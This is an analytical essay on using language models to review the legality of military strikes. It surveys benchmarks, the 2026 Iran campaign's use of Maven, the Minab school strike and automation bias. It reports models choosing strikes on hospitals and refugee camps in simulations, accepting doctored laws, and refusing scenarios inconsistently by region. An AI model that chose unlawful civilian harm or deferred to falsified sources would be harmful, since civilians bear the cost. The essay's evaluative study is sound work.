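*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested three language models that were already fairly old: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air war. Every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, half of which were strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

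Drinkall used four measures. Two count the strikes on civilian and on dual-use targets in each simulation. The other two use a fixed casualty figure for each type of target, the average of three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. One averages the figures for all the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose. The other takes the figure for the model's worst strike in each simulation and averages it over the simulations.

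| Model, tested in 2025 | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The percentages are shares of simulations. Each simulation had up to 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions over 14 turns, and a single civilian strike made the whole simulation count as a breach. But Gemini's 16.7 per cent is 5 simulations out of 30, and its average implies 27 civilian strikes in those five. When it made any civilian strikes, it usually made several. Choices also got worse as the wars went on, with the average casualty figure rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

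The dual-use strikes may well have been lawful, since armies often have good reason to bomb a bridge. Drinkall also acknowledges that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged them to choose strikes, and that the study has no baseline for acceptable behaviour. Nobody gave human officers the same options, so the models' choices can't be compared with theirs.

Even with a human comparison, the experiment would provide little evidence about legal review, because choosing a target is a different task from checking someone else's choice. A model that picks a hospital in a simulated war might still object if it found the hospital in a target file. A model that never picks one might approve dropping the large bomb at noon on a rocket store next to a hospital, because the file mentions the hospital only on page three, as a clinic. Headquarters need help with cases like the rocket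 store, not with recognizing that a refugee camp is off limits.

Refusing an openly illegal request is easier still. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models requests that explicitly violated the law of war, and most refused, though not always clearly. Target files rarely make it so explicit that a strike would be illegal.

### Models that write plans

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a harder task in January and February 2026. The models had to act as the commander and write plans for 136 scenarios, which were based on real conflicts since 1945 with the names removed.

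In one scenario, rebels with heavy weapons hold the top floors of a six-storey building that overlooks the government's supply road. A maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people stands behind the building, which would fall on the hospital's roof if it collapsed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed leaving the building standing, confusing the rebels with a fake radio order and sending tanks down the road. It included a confident legal passage on distinction and proportionality. A lawyer who read only that passage would have missed the danger in another part of the plan, which told snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that blowing up vehicles in the courtyard next to the hospital would probably kill many of the civilians the plan was meant to spare.

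Three experts in military law wrote the marking scheme, a set of checklists covering points such as protected sites and excessive harm. Three AI models applied it by majority vote. The main legal score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plans respected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0. Three large models that anyone can download scored between 75.6 and 82.2, and three small ones that run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5. Compressing the small models to make them faster lowered their scores further, in one case to 7.5 per cent. The small models' low scores are a problem for putting a legal check in every command post, because a post that has lost its radio link would need software that runs on the equipment it has.

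The best model scored 92 per cent per constraint, but it would get every constraint in a plan right less often. If a plan raises three constraints and the errors are independent, it would get all three right about 78 per cent of the time. The prompts may also have raised the scores. The sample prompt that Li and colleagues print tells the model to deal with proportionality and points to the hospital, whereas real files don't usually identify the legal problem in advance. The three AI markers, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, were also among the nine models tested, so they were partly marking their own work.

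Models that recognised more of the constraints also broke fewer of them, which suggests that most violations came from overlooking a rule rather than recognising and ignoring it. Reasoning at length before answering raised the scores of all five models that had this mode by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Excessive force made up 38 per cent of violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent.

A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to how well it applied the law. GPT-5.4 refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude 8.1 per cent, but Claude's plans met more constraints. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as bad. A legal desk that used such a model would get reviews in some wars but not in others, for reasons unrelated to the strike.

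Li and colleagues also removed or contradicted parts of the scenarios. Their score for this measures tactics rather than law, but how the models failed also matters for legal review. When details about terrain and nearby civilians were missing, the models often just compared troop numbers instead of asking for more information. When two reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other, whereas a lawyer who sees that the informant and the satellite picture disagree about the warehouse should stop and ask why. With 40 per cent of the facts in conflict, Claude's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.48.

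### Models that check plans

The published test closest to an actual legal review is in an appendix to a paper by Li and colleagues. Before relying on AI markers, they had five models judge 27 plans as lawful or unlawful and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. On average, the models agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time when given the experts' checklists and 71.1 per cent without them.

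These averages combine two kinds of mistake with very different consequences. The published error rates only fit if the experts found 13 of the plans lawful and 14 unlawful, and from that one can work out what the five models got wrong between them:

| Early 2026, five models together | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful plans wrongly flagged | 4 of 65 | 13 of 65 |
| Unlawful plans wrongly cleared | 11 of 70 | 26 of 70 |

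Without a checklist, the models cleared more than a third of the plans that the experts considered unlawful, and they still cleared about one in six when given one.

Real target files would contain far fewer unlawful strikes than this sample, if Dunlap is right that planners seldom propose anything plainly illegal. Suppose 20 files in 1,000 are unlawful and the models make mistakes at the same rates as they did with the checklist. They would catch about 17 of the 20 and clear the other 3. They would also flag about 60 lawful strikes, so most of their objections would be wrong. Accuracy alone is nearly useless for judging such software, because a program that cleared all 1,000 files without reading them would be 98 per cent accurate.

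A rate of three missed strikes in 1,000 could still be better than a hurried lawyer's, but nobody has published a figure for lawyers. The sample of 27 is tiny, and much of the hard legal thinking went into the checklists before the models started. Stronger models have come out since February 2026, and one of them might do much better without a checklist, so these scores are not necessarily a limit on what software can do.

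### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared GPT-4o with judges by giving it a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's, which followed precedent, much like those of law students who had taken the same test. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, and none worked.

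A later experiment tested AI models and human judges on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the models applied the rules without a mistake, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. He didn't think this settled the matter, because law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges.

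Some of this rigidity would be welcome in a legal adviser, since whether the clinic is protected should not depend on how much the person reading the file hates the armed group. But the appeal gave GPT-4o a precedent to follow, and no precedent fixes how many casualties 300 rockets would justify. The lawyer in the targeting cell also has to find out whether the facts are true, while an appeal court receives them from a trial.

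Models are good at explaining law to people who already know what to ask. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a blind test by Stanford researchers in which 16 American law professors wrote 40 questions on contract law and rated the AI's answers above their colleagues'. Working out the law from a description of events seems to be harder. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, August 2026) reports a pilot test in which models had to reason from realistic scenarios about human rights law and propose remedies. Overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577 out of 1, and on one task a model scored 0.025. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and human rights law is not the law of armed conflict. But a strike review is more like the second test, because the reviewer has to identify the legal questions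 from the facts.

### The same strike in different words

A lawyer who clears a strike should still clear it if a colleague rewrites the file without changing the facts. Language models may not be this consistent. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of models as interpreters of legal terms, cites recent evidence that their readings are highly sensitive to the wording of the question.

Two studies of AI judges, neither about law, give some idea of how much rewording a request affects their answers. One of them, *JudgeSense* (2026), tested 25 judges on 880 items. Because a model may answer identical requests differently, the study first measured how often each judge agreed with itself when a request was repeated, and then how much that agreement fell when the request was reworded. Agreement fell on all four tasks, but by enough to matter in practice on only two. The largest drop, 0.181,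 was on a task that used an ordered scale, and the next largest was 0.057. This is a little worrying for proportionality, which is also a matter of degree, unlike looking up a clinic on a list.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put ten questions to two AI judges, 20 times each, under two sets of instructions meant to be equivalent. For several questions, the majority verdict across the 20 rounds changed from one set to the other. Verdicts on questions that were already close calls became even less stable, and those are the questions for which a commander most needs a lawyer. However, ten questions is very few, and the second set also asked for step-by-step work, so the two sets differed in more than wording.

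False documents distorted models' answers much more than changes of wording did. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws amend, repeal or extend one another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.5 per cent right without the relevant laws and 97.5 per cent when given them. When the researchers altered the laws to point to a wrong answer, for example by changing a date or an exception, the score fell to 14.0 per cent, although the instructions allowed the model to disregard misleading material. Larger models were not safer. The smallest drop was in a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), while one with 120 billion scored 13.4 per cent.

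The study tested only older models and no human lawyers, who might also be fooled by a doctored statute. But Gemini had often answered correctly before it was shown the false text, and then changed its answer. If someone gave a similar model the Justice Department's secret memorandum on the boat strikes, it might treat it as settled that the country was at war with the cartels and go on to check whether the bomb was too large.

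The same study gives a reason to distrust multiple-choice tests of legal skill. On questions from professional law exams, Gemini still chose the right option more than half the time after the researchers removed the question and left only the four answers.

### What a valid test would need

No published test has given software a real target file and compared its finding with a lawyer's. In *Testing the Limits* (August 2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, argue that the whole system of testing misses this kind of use. They write that AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is fit to sell don't cover international law or military decisions. The companies mostly test models under calm, fixed conditions, whereas in the war with Iran, American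 forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, with AI helping to generate and rank them.

Shoker and Dorsey want the military to test the model together with its data, screens, operators and the pace at which they work, and to prove that the combination can meet the law before using it. They are right that a model's score alone isn't enough, because people may accept a machine's answer without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. But the burden of proof should apply to the present system as well. If the software has to pass a test that no military lawyer has ever taken, the military could end up keeping the present system even if it is worse.

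The Pentagon reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians in an area by 97 per cent during an Army exercise, which would reduce an hour-long check to less than two minutes. As Shoker and Dorsey point out, nobody has independently verified this, and the figure doesn't show whether the information was right.

A better test would use real files, including drafts that lawyers rejected or sent back and cases like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the file was wrong. Most of this material is secret, so the armed forces would have to give outside testers security clearance. If the military's own buyers ran the test, they would have a motive to pass a product they had already paid for.

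The files should have gaps. In one version of the warehouse case, the testers could leave out when the trucks are coming. In another, two of the three reports of rockets could turn out to come from the same informant. The best response to either might be a question, so a test that accepts only "lawful" or "unlawful" would penalise a careful reviewer. The testers could record the reviewer's questions and answer them from a prepared sheet.

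Scoring has to allow for the disagreement among experts that Statman and colleagues found. A panel of experienced lawyers could mark each file independently. If nearly all of them object to a strike that the software cleared, that counts as a miss. If they split, as they would over 12 casualties in the earlier example, the testers should report the software's answer without marking it right or wrong. They can still check that the software's casualty limit stays the same when they reorder the pages or reword the instructions. Missed unlawful strikes and false alarms need separate scores, because missing an unlawful strike may kill people, while a false alarm usually causes delay.

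Finally, judge advocates should review the same files under the same time limits, some with two hours and others with 30 seconds. Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock, whose work the Asser Institute in The Hague publicised in 2025, question the assumptions behind comparing humans with AI and whether the comparison helps much in deciding if an attack is lawful. Software can outperform a tired lawyer and still be wrong. But a commander who has software and can't reach a lawyer must decide whether to use it, and the lawyers' scores would show what he loses by not having one.

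Such a test would be expensive, though not by military standards. Li and colleagues needed three to five hours of checking and expert marking for each scenario. At that rate, 1,000 files would take 3,000 to 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for two or three lawyers. The panel would have to mark the files only once, and the testers could reuse them whenever the model changed, as long as the files stayed out of its training data.

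## What changes when a lawyer signs off on a machine's finding

Suppose a headquarters buys review software that has passed a fair test, but the commander still wants a judge advocate's name on every finding. The file on a warehouse strike then ends with "no legal objection" and a lawyer's initials. The initials might mean that she spent an hour on the file, that she skimmed a one-page draft, or that she approved a general rule about rocket stores last spring and has never heard of this warehouse.

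### Three divisions of labour

In the most cautious arrangement, the software drafts a finding on every target and a lawyer reviews every draft. For the warehouse, the draft recommends using the large bomb at night, and she can open the file behind it. She can catch most of the software's own mistakes. If it got the clinic's distance wrong, the satellite picture will show the error. If the draft leaves out the danger from 300 exploding rockets, she may think of that herself. But if she reads only the draft, she can't see what it left out, and if the file is wrong about who sleeps in the clinic, she can find out only by phoning someone.

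A headquarters with too many targets for a lawyer to study each one properly can let the software clear routine cases and send only the doubtful ones to a lawyer. In the earlier example of 1,000 files, the software flags 17 of the 20 unlawful strikes and about 60 lawful ones. The lawyer can study these files properly and correct the false alarms, but the other 3 unlawful strikes are among the roughly 920 files that no lawyer opens.

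The lawyer could check a random sample of the cleared files, but rare mistakes are hard to find that way. A sample of 100 has only about a 29 per cent chance of including at least one of the 3 mistakes. Sorting also works badly when nothing in a file reveals the error. The software refers files that look doubtful, and a file that describes a school as a barracks looks routine if no report contradicts it.

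Lawyers can also approve the rules in advance without reviewing individual strikes. Armed forces already do some of this without software. Once a command declares an armed group hostile, its troops may attack any member of the group they positively identify. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) traces the decisions that follow such a declaration when software separates targets from everyone else. Someone chooses the method and then the features it will use, which might include whom a person telephones. The software classifies each person, and the force has to find the ones it has marked. Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets applies at every stage, including those long before an operator looks at a screen.

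A lawyer who reviews only the software's rules can prevent many wrongful strikes at once, for example by rejecting a rule that counts anyone who drives to the warehouse as a fighter. But because she doesn't see the names on the resulting list, she can't catch the software mistaking a delivery driver for a fighter under a good rule. If 95 per cent of the people on a list of 1,000 are fighters, 50 people are on it by mistake.

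Wolf's example is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine, it rated most residents from 1 to 100 and flagged anyone above a threshold as a suspected militant. An operator then checked only that the person was male, because the armed groups had no known female operatives. The facts are disputed, and Israel has argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which it says it verifies targets as it would without AI. If the magazine is right, the operator's check could catch a mistake only if the person was a woman.

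### Under three minutes a target

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. A hypothetical team of four lawyers, each working 12 hours that day without a break, would have had 2,880 minutes to review them all, or less than three minutes per target.

In that time a lawyer can read a one-page draft and check the date on a picture. She can't question the intelligence officer who wrote the file without using up the time allotted to several other targets. Giving every target half an hour would take 42 lawyers.

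The real review was probably less rushed than this, because staff prepare many of the first day's targets in a planned air campaign long before it starts. If the same four lawyers had spread the work over ten days, they would have had nearly half an hour for each target. Later weeks may have been harder. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and by then staff were presumably finding more of the targets as they went along.

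| Campaign | Targets a day | Minutes per target for four lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999, if all the reviews took place during the bombing | 26 | 111 |
| Iran, 2026, after three weeks | 300 to 500 | 6 to 10 |
| Iran, 2026, first day | 1,000 | just under 3 |

Letting software sort the files is attractive mainly because it gives the lawyers more time for the doubtful cases. With only 77 of those to read, the four lawyers would have 37 minutes for each, even on the first day, but they would not read the other 923.

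### The campaign against Iran

According to senior officials cited by the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. Commanders could ask it for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Central Command used Claude through Maven during the campaign. By September, more than 100,000 people were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

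Officials described people as making the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that the tools helped "our leaders" decide faster than the enemy could react. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said a commander could pick a target and the forces to strike it by clicking on a screen. These remarks are about speed and don't establish what anyone had to check before clicking.

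The claim that Maven can also do legal reasoning is still second-hand, so we can't assume that judge advocates in this war were signing a machine's legal findings. The evidence that targets reached reviewers through the machine is much stronger. A lawyer reviewing such a target writes her own finding, but the software has already influenced which target she sees, what evidence comes with it and how soon the next one arrives.

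Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that reviewers had an "exceedingly small" window to confirm that targets were legitimate, and that mistakes would follow (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The White House maintained that every target struck in the first 38 days of the war was legitimate.

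The legal questions may also have become harder as the war went on. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Once the missile batteries and radar stations are gone, a staff that still has to propose targets will probably propose more bridges, factories and other places whose military value is disputable. Software that refills the list in minutes gives lawyers more of these targets to review without giving them more time.

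### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian reports at first put the death toll at 168, and the local prosecutor reduced the figure to 156 in April. Some accounts still put it at 175.

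The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once been inside the base. A wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. American databases reportedly kept listing the whole site as military, a detail from a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. By 2018 satellite pictures showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

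At least two later checks could have caught the error. According to The New York Times (2026), intelligence officers are supposed to compare old database entries with newer imagery, though Iran's navy had not been a priority for the agency that keeps the entries. Reviewers would also have checked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If something had seemed odd, they could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite pictures. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had done so. A reviewer who had only the old information would have had little reason to request one.

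A preliminary military inquiry concluded in March that the United States was responsible and that old targeting data may have been the cause. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Central Command received the findings of a second, independent investigation in April, according to the Californian television station KEYT, but an official said the failures went back years and needed more study. The Pentagon had not released any findings by 26 November. Associated Press (2026) quoted an official as saying the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school.

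AI's role in the error is unproven. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Semafor's sources blamed people. The Arms Control Association cites a preliminary assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but also calls AI's role unclear. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but the article itself lists overreliance on AI as one of several failures, along with the old intelligence and deep staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the site.

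Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do. Palantir answered that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Palantir later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, since a company can add a check that nobody had asked for. But if the report is accurate, people were relying on a safeguard that didn't exist, which matters a good deal for legal review.

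Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong if an American analyst had recorded the changes in 2019, because the legal test is what an attacker could reasonably have found out. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), law professor Rebecca Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible and compares Minab with the 2015 bombing of the hospital in Kunduz and a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. She is right that the American military was making mistakes of this kind before it had Maven.

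The unreleased findings may show whether a judge advocate cleared the site and how long the review took. A lawyer reading a draft on every target would have seen this site described as a naval base, and would have had no reason to question that unless she noticed the football pitch in a recent picture. Software that cleared routine cases would probably have cleared this one, because a naval base is a routine target. Lawyers who approved rules in advance might have done better by requiring someone to compare every old entry with a new picture before it went forward. But the intelligence officers apparently had such a rule already, so the software would have had to enforce it.

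### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The staff who expected Maven to warn them may have been showing automation bias, which can mean trusting that nothing is wrong when a machine gives no warning, as well as trusting its advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both forms in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched the instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only about three in five of the events it failed to point out, while those without it noticed nearly all of them. When the aid recommended the wrong action, the students using it followed the recommendation about two times in three, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

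*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify military aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI, and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of lawyers, a half-day introduction to the software could make them worse at checking its findings.

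Neither experiment used lawyers or target files. A judge advocate could lose her professional licence and has years of practice at finding errors in other people's drafts, so she may well do better than a student watching dials, though she may also do worse after reviewing 200 correct drafts in a shift.

A headquarters could measure how often its lawyers miss errors in the machine's drafts. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays, and a legal office could similarly plant 20 faulty drafts among 1,000. If the lawyers catch 12, they are missing 40 per cent of this kind of error, and their sign-off is correspondingly weaker evidence that a draft is sound. Some of the planted drafts should leave out a fact, because omissions are harder to notice than wrong facts. The office would also need a reliable way to remove the planted drafts before anybody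 acted on one.

### What software could catch

The same carelessness is a reason to want software that checks people. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI can make this error faster if it merely copies what staff already do, and said that armed forces rarely ask for tools that would prevent it.

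Such a tool does not need to be sophisticated. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts suggested software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. In 1999 Montgomery compared strike lists line by line because nobody else was doing it. Software can do that sort of work for 1,000 targets and check the last as thoroughly as the first. It could also have found the analyst's 2019 note if someone had connected the two databases.

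If this check flags 50 of the 1,000 targets, the four lawyers could spend 20 minutes on each and still have nearly 2 minutes for each of the others. Here the software can raise a doubt but can't clear a strike, so if it misses a school, the lawyers still review that file, with only about a minute less than they would have had without the software. But they have to keep reading the files it didn't flag, and Skitka's results with students suggest they would read those less carefully.

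Better detection doesn't always spare civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes the night in 2019 when American troops raided the hideout of the Islamic State's leader in Syria. Maven detected a van that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third lost an arm. The survivor said he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home, but the American military rejected his account. If he was telling the truth, Maven detected the van correctly and the mistake was in deciding what it was.

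Shabibi also found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which instead increased. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the United States loosened its rules for strikes there in the same year that Maven arrived, and the number of strikes that used the software is secret.

### Firing back at artillery

Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer in the Texas National Guard and a law student, argues for the software in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). She writes about counterfire, which means shooting back at enemy artillery. Gun crews move soon after firing, so a slow reply hits an empty field or people who have arrived there since. The legal question is easier than for a bridge, because an enemy gun is always a military objective. The remaining questions are whether the gun is still there and who is near it.

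Ezekannagha examines Maven, TITAN and ASTARTE, systems that process large amounts of data quickly and recommend attacks. She argues that using them can be a feasible precaution, since a commander learns more in the same time. The law also requires commanders to assess the available information in good faith, and she asks whether a commander who ignores such a tool, or never learns to use it, might fail that duty. If so, the software would raise the legal standard as well as speed up decisions, particularly when commanders are not responding to incoming fire and have more time to review the information.

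Ezekannagha worries most about recommendations in which the proportionality judgement already seems settled. Artillery units work from attack guidance, which fixes in advance how to fire at each type of target. If the guidance calls for 12 shells against a gun, that may be fine in open country, but the software will recommend the same 12 for a gun beside a clinic unless somebody has set it to account for clinics. She therefore wants operators to be able to edit every fire command. If they can't, she writes, the system is in effect making the legal decision, even though a person formally authorises the shot.

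She recommends that units check their databases on a schedule, name someone at each level to look after the system, and train people to recognise faulty inputs. They should also hold regular exercises and specify who may change the no-strike list, the settings for estimating civilian harm and the limits taken from the rules of engagement. In this arrangement, the legal work comes before the target appears. None of her five recommendations gives judge advocates a specific role, though approving changes to those settings would be an obvious one.

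Her argument is legal, and she offers no trial results showing that the systems reduce civilian harm. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, are more doubtful. They write that developers rarely build proportionality safeguards into such systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible. They also note that Maven began as a video analysis tool and became a targeting system as operators experimented with it, so a legal review of the original tool would not have covered its later use.

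Both articles recommend that a person be able to override the machine, but in counterfire that person may have 20 seconds to do so. An operator who sees no clinic on the screen will rarely change the 12 shells. In that case, the legal judgement probably belongs to whoever wrote the attack guidance months earlier and to whoever last updated the map.

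## Who can stop a strike once the check is in software

In the Lieber Institute's *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, predicts that software will move legal decisions from the field to headquarters. She explains that officials from several departments in Washington already agree on which body of law applies to a conflict. They less often discuss which facts should count in judging a target, and very rarely whether a particular strike meets the law. Military lawyers in the field make most of those judgments. With software, somebody has to choose the relevant facts and decide how much certainty is enough before the first target appears. That work happens in an office over months, and the State and Justice Departments may well want to take part.

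Her example is a program that predicts how dangerous a detained civilian is, because the Geneva Conventions allow an army to detain civilians only if they pose an imperative threat. Lawyers and programmers choose the features, such as past hostile acts, age and tribal ties, and train the program on past cases. A judge advocate then reads the prediction and advises the commander. Today a lawyer who thinks tribal ties reveal little can ignore them, but a lawyer using the program would first have to find out that they had raised the score, and then persuade a distant office to change it.

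Deeks says only that this "may" happen, and she expects the military to resist sharing such choices or turning flexible standards into numbers. She also sees benefits, and her later essay, the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), adds that such software could make past decisions easier to reconstruct and audit. In both essays a military lawyer still makes the final legal assessment, at least until wars become too fast for that. Putting the law into code therefore gives headquarters an earlier say, but field lawyers keep theirs unless the armed forces later drop that final assessment to save time.

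It is still unclear how far the Pentagon has automated legal review. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) stated on 12 March, before The Week's report about Maven, that the military was reportedly using AI in Iran even to evaluate whether targeting was legal. It gives no details, so the evidence is second-hand.

### Who holds the settings

Suppose a command's software flags any strike expected to cause more than 0.1 casualties per rocket destroyed. Using the large bomb at noon is expected to cause 0.133, so the software flags it. If somebody raises the limit to 0.15, the same strike passes without anyone having to argue with a lawyer.

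The commander might control this setting, since he knows the operation and is responsible for the strike. Commanders already adjust their own rules of engagement, which are orders that a commander with the authority may loosen. But the limit on excessive harm is law, and no commander may loosen it. Software could easily show both on the same screen, and a commander in a hurry could loosen the legal limit by mistake.

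Senior uniformed lawyers know the law better and aren't seeking approval for a strike of their own. Coppersmith, who wanted the Air Force's legal corps to build its own legal AI, pointed to the law firm Clifford Chance, which had a contract-review program adapted to its own expertise. But a Defense Secretary can replace the top lawyers, as Hegseth did in 2025. A new Judge Advocate General could change a setting in the software in an afternoon, while it would take years to change the habits of several thousand lawyers.

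The Pentagon's general counsel or the Justice Department could also set the software's limit, which would at least give every command the same reading of the law. Their opinions already bind judge advocates, but a lawyer now has to work out how an opinion applies to a particular target, such as a clinic, and may notice that it doesn't fit. A software setting would apply the opinion to every target immediately, without that step.

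A technology office could react fastest. If an enemy puts tyres on tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them, the attacker has to update its software, perhaps within hours. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* uses this example to discuss when such a change needs a new legal review. An engineer may see the update as a repair, but a lawyer may see it as a new rule about what the force can attack, because the software might now also match a lorry loaded with tyres.

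The last candidate is the vendor. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), note that companies often hold the performance data a legal reviewer needs, and that contracts and trade secrets can make it hard to share. A government may not even know who has access to a system. The Brennan Center reports that in 2025 the US Army warned it couldn't tell whether unauthorised users could get into the applications and data of a battlefield communications system built by the contractors Palantir and Anduril. The Army has apparently reduced the problem since. A command with the same problem in its legal software would be unable to tell who had raised the limit to 0.15.

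American law does little to settle who can stop a strike once the check is in software. Statutes passed in 2004 forbid Pentagon staff to interfere with a judge advocate's advice. If the finding comes from software, an official who changes a limit in the software could argue that he has not interfered with anyone's advice.

### The six parts of a veto

A lawyer's objection reliably stops an unlawful strike only if six conditions hold. Whether they still hold after automation depends on how a headquarters divides the work between the lawyer and the software.

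| Part of the veto | Lawyer reviews every draft | Lawyer reviews flagged files only | Lawyer approves rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | Yes, if she has time to ask | For flagged files | None about the particular strike |
| Power to delay | Yes, if the strike needs her sign-off | If a flag locks the file | If the rules make the software lock it |
| A named person answers | The commander answers her | Only for flagged files | Only if the software demands a name |
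| A route outside the command | Her senior lawyers | Her senior lawyers, for flagged files | Only automatic copies |
| Somebody is liable | Commander, perhaps lawyer | Commander, with a better excuse | Commander, with a better excuse |
| No replacement without a record | Her posting leaves a record, but a new setting may not | The same | Depends entirely on the software's log |

Software has an advantage over a lawyer in access to facts, because it can search every database connected to it. But it can't question the informant's handler about the warehouse unless someone is there to answer. And if it is instructed to assume that a boat carries drugs, it is in no better position to check this than a lawyer given the same instruction.

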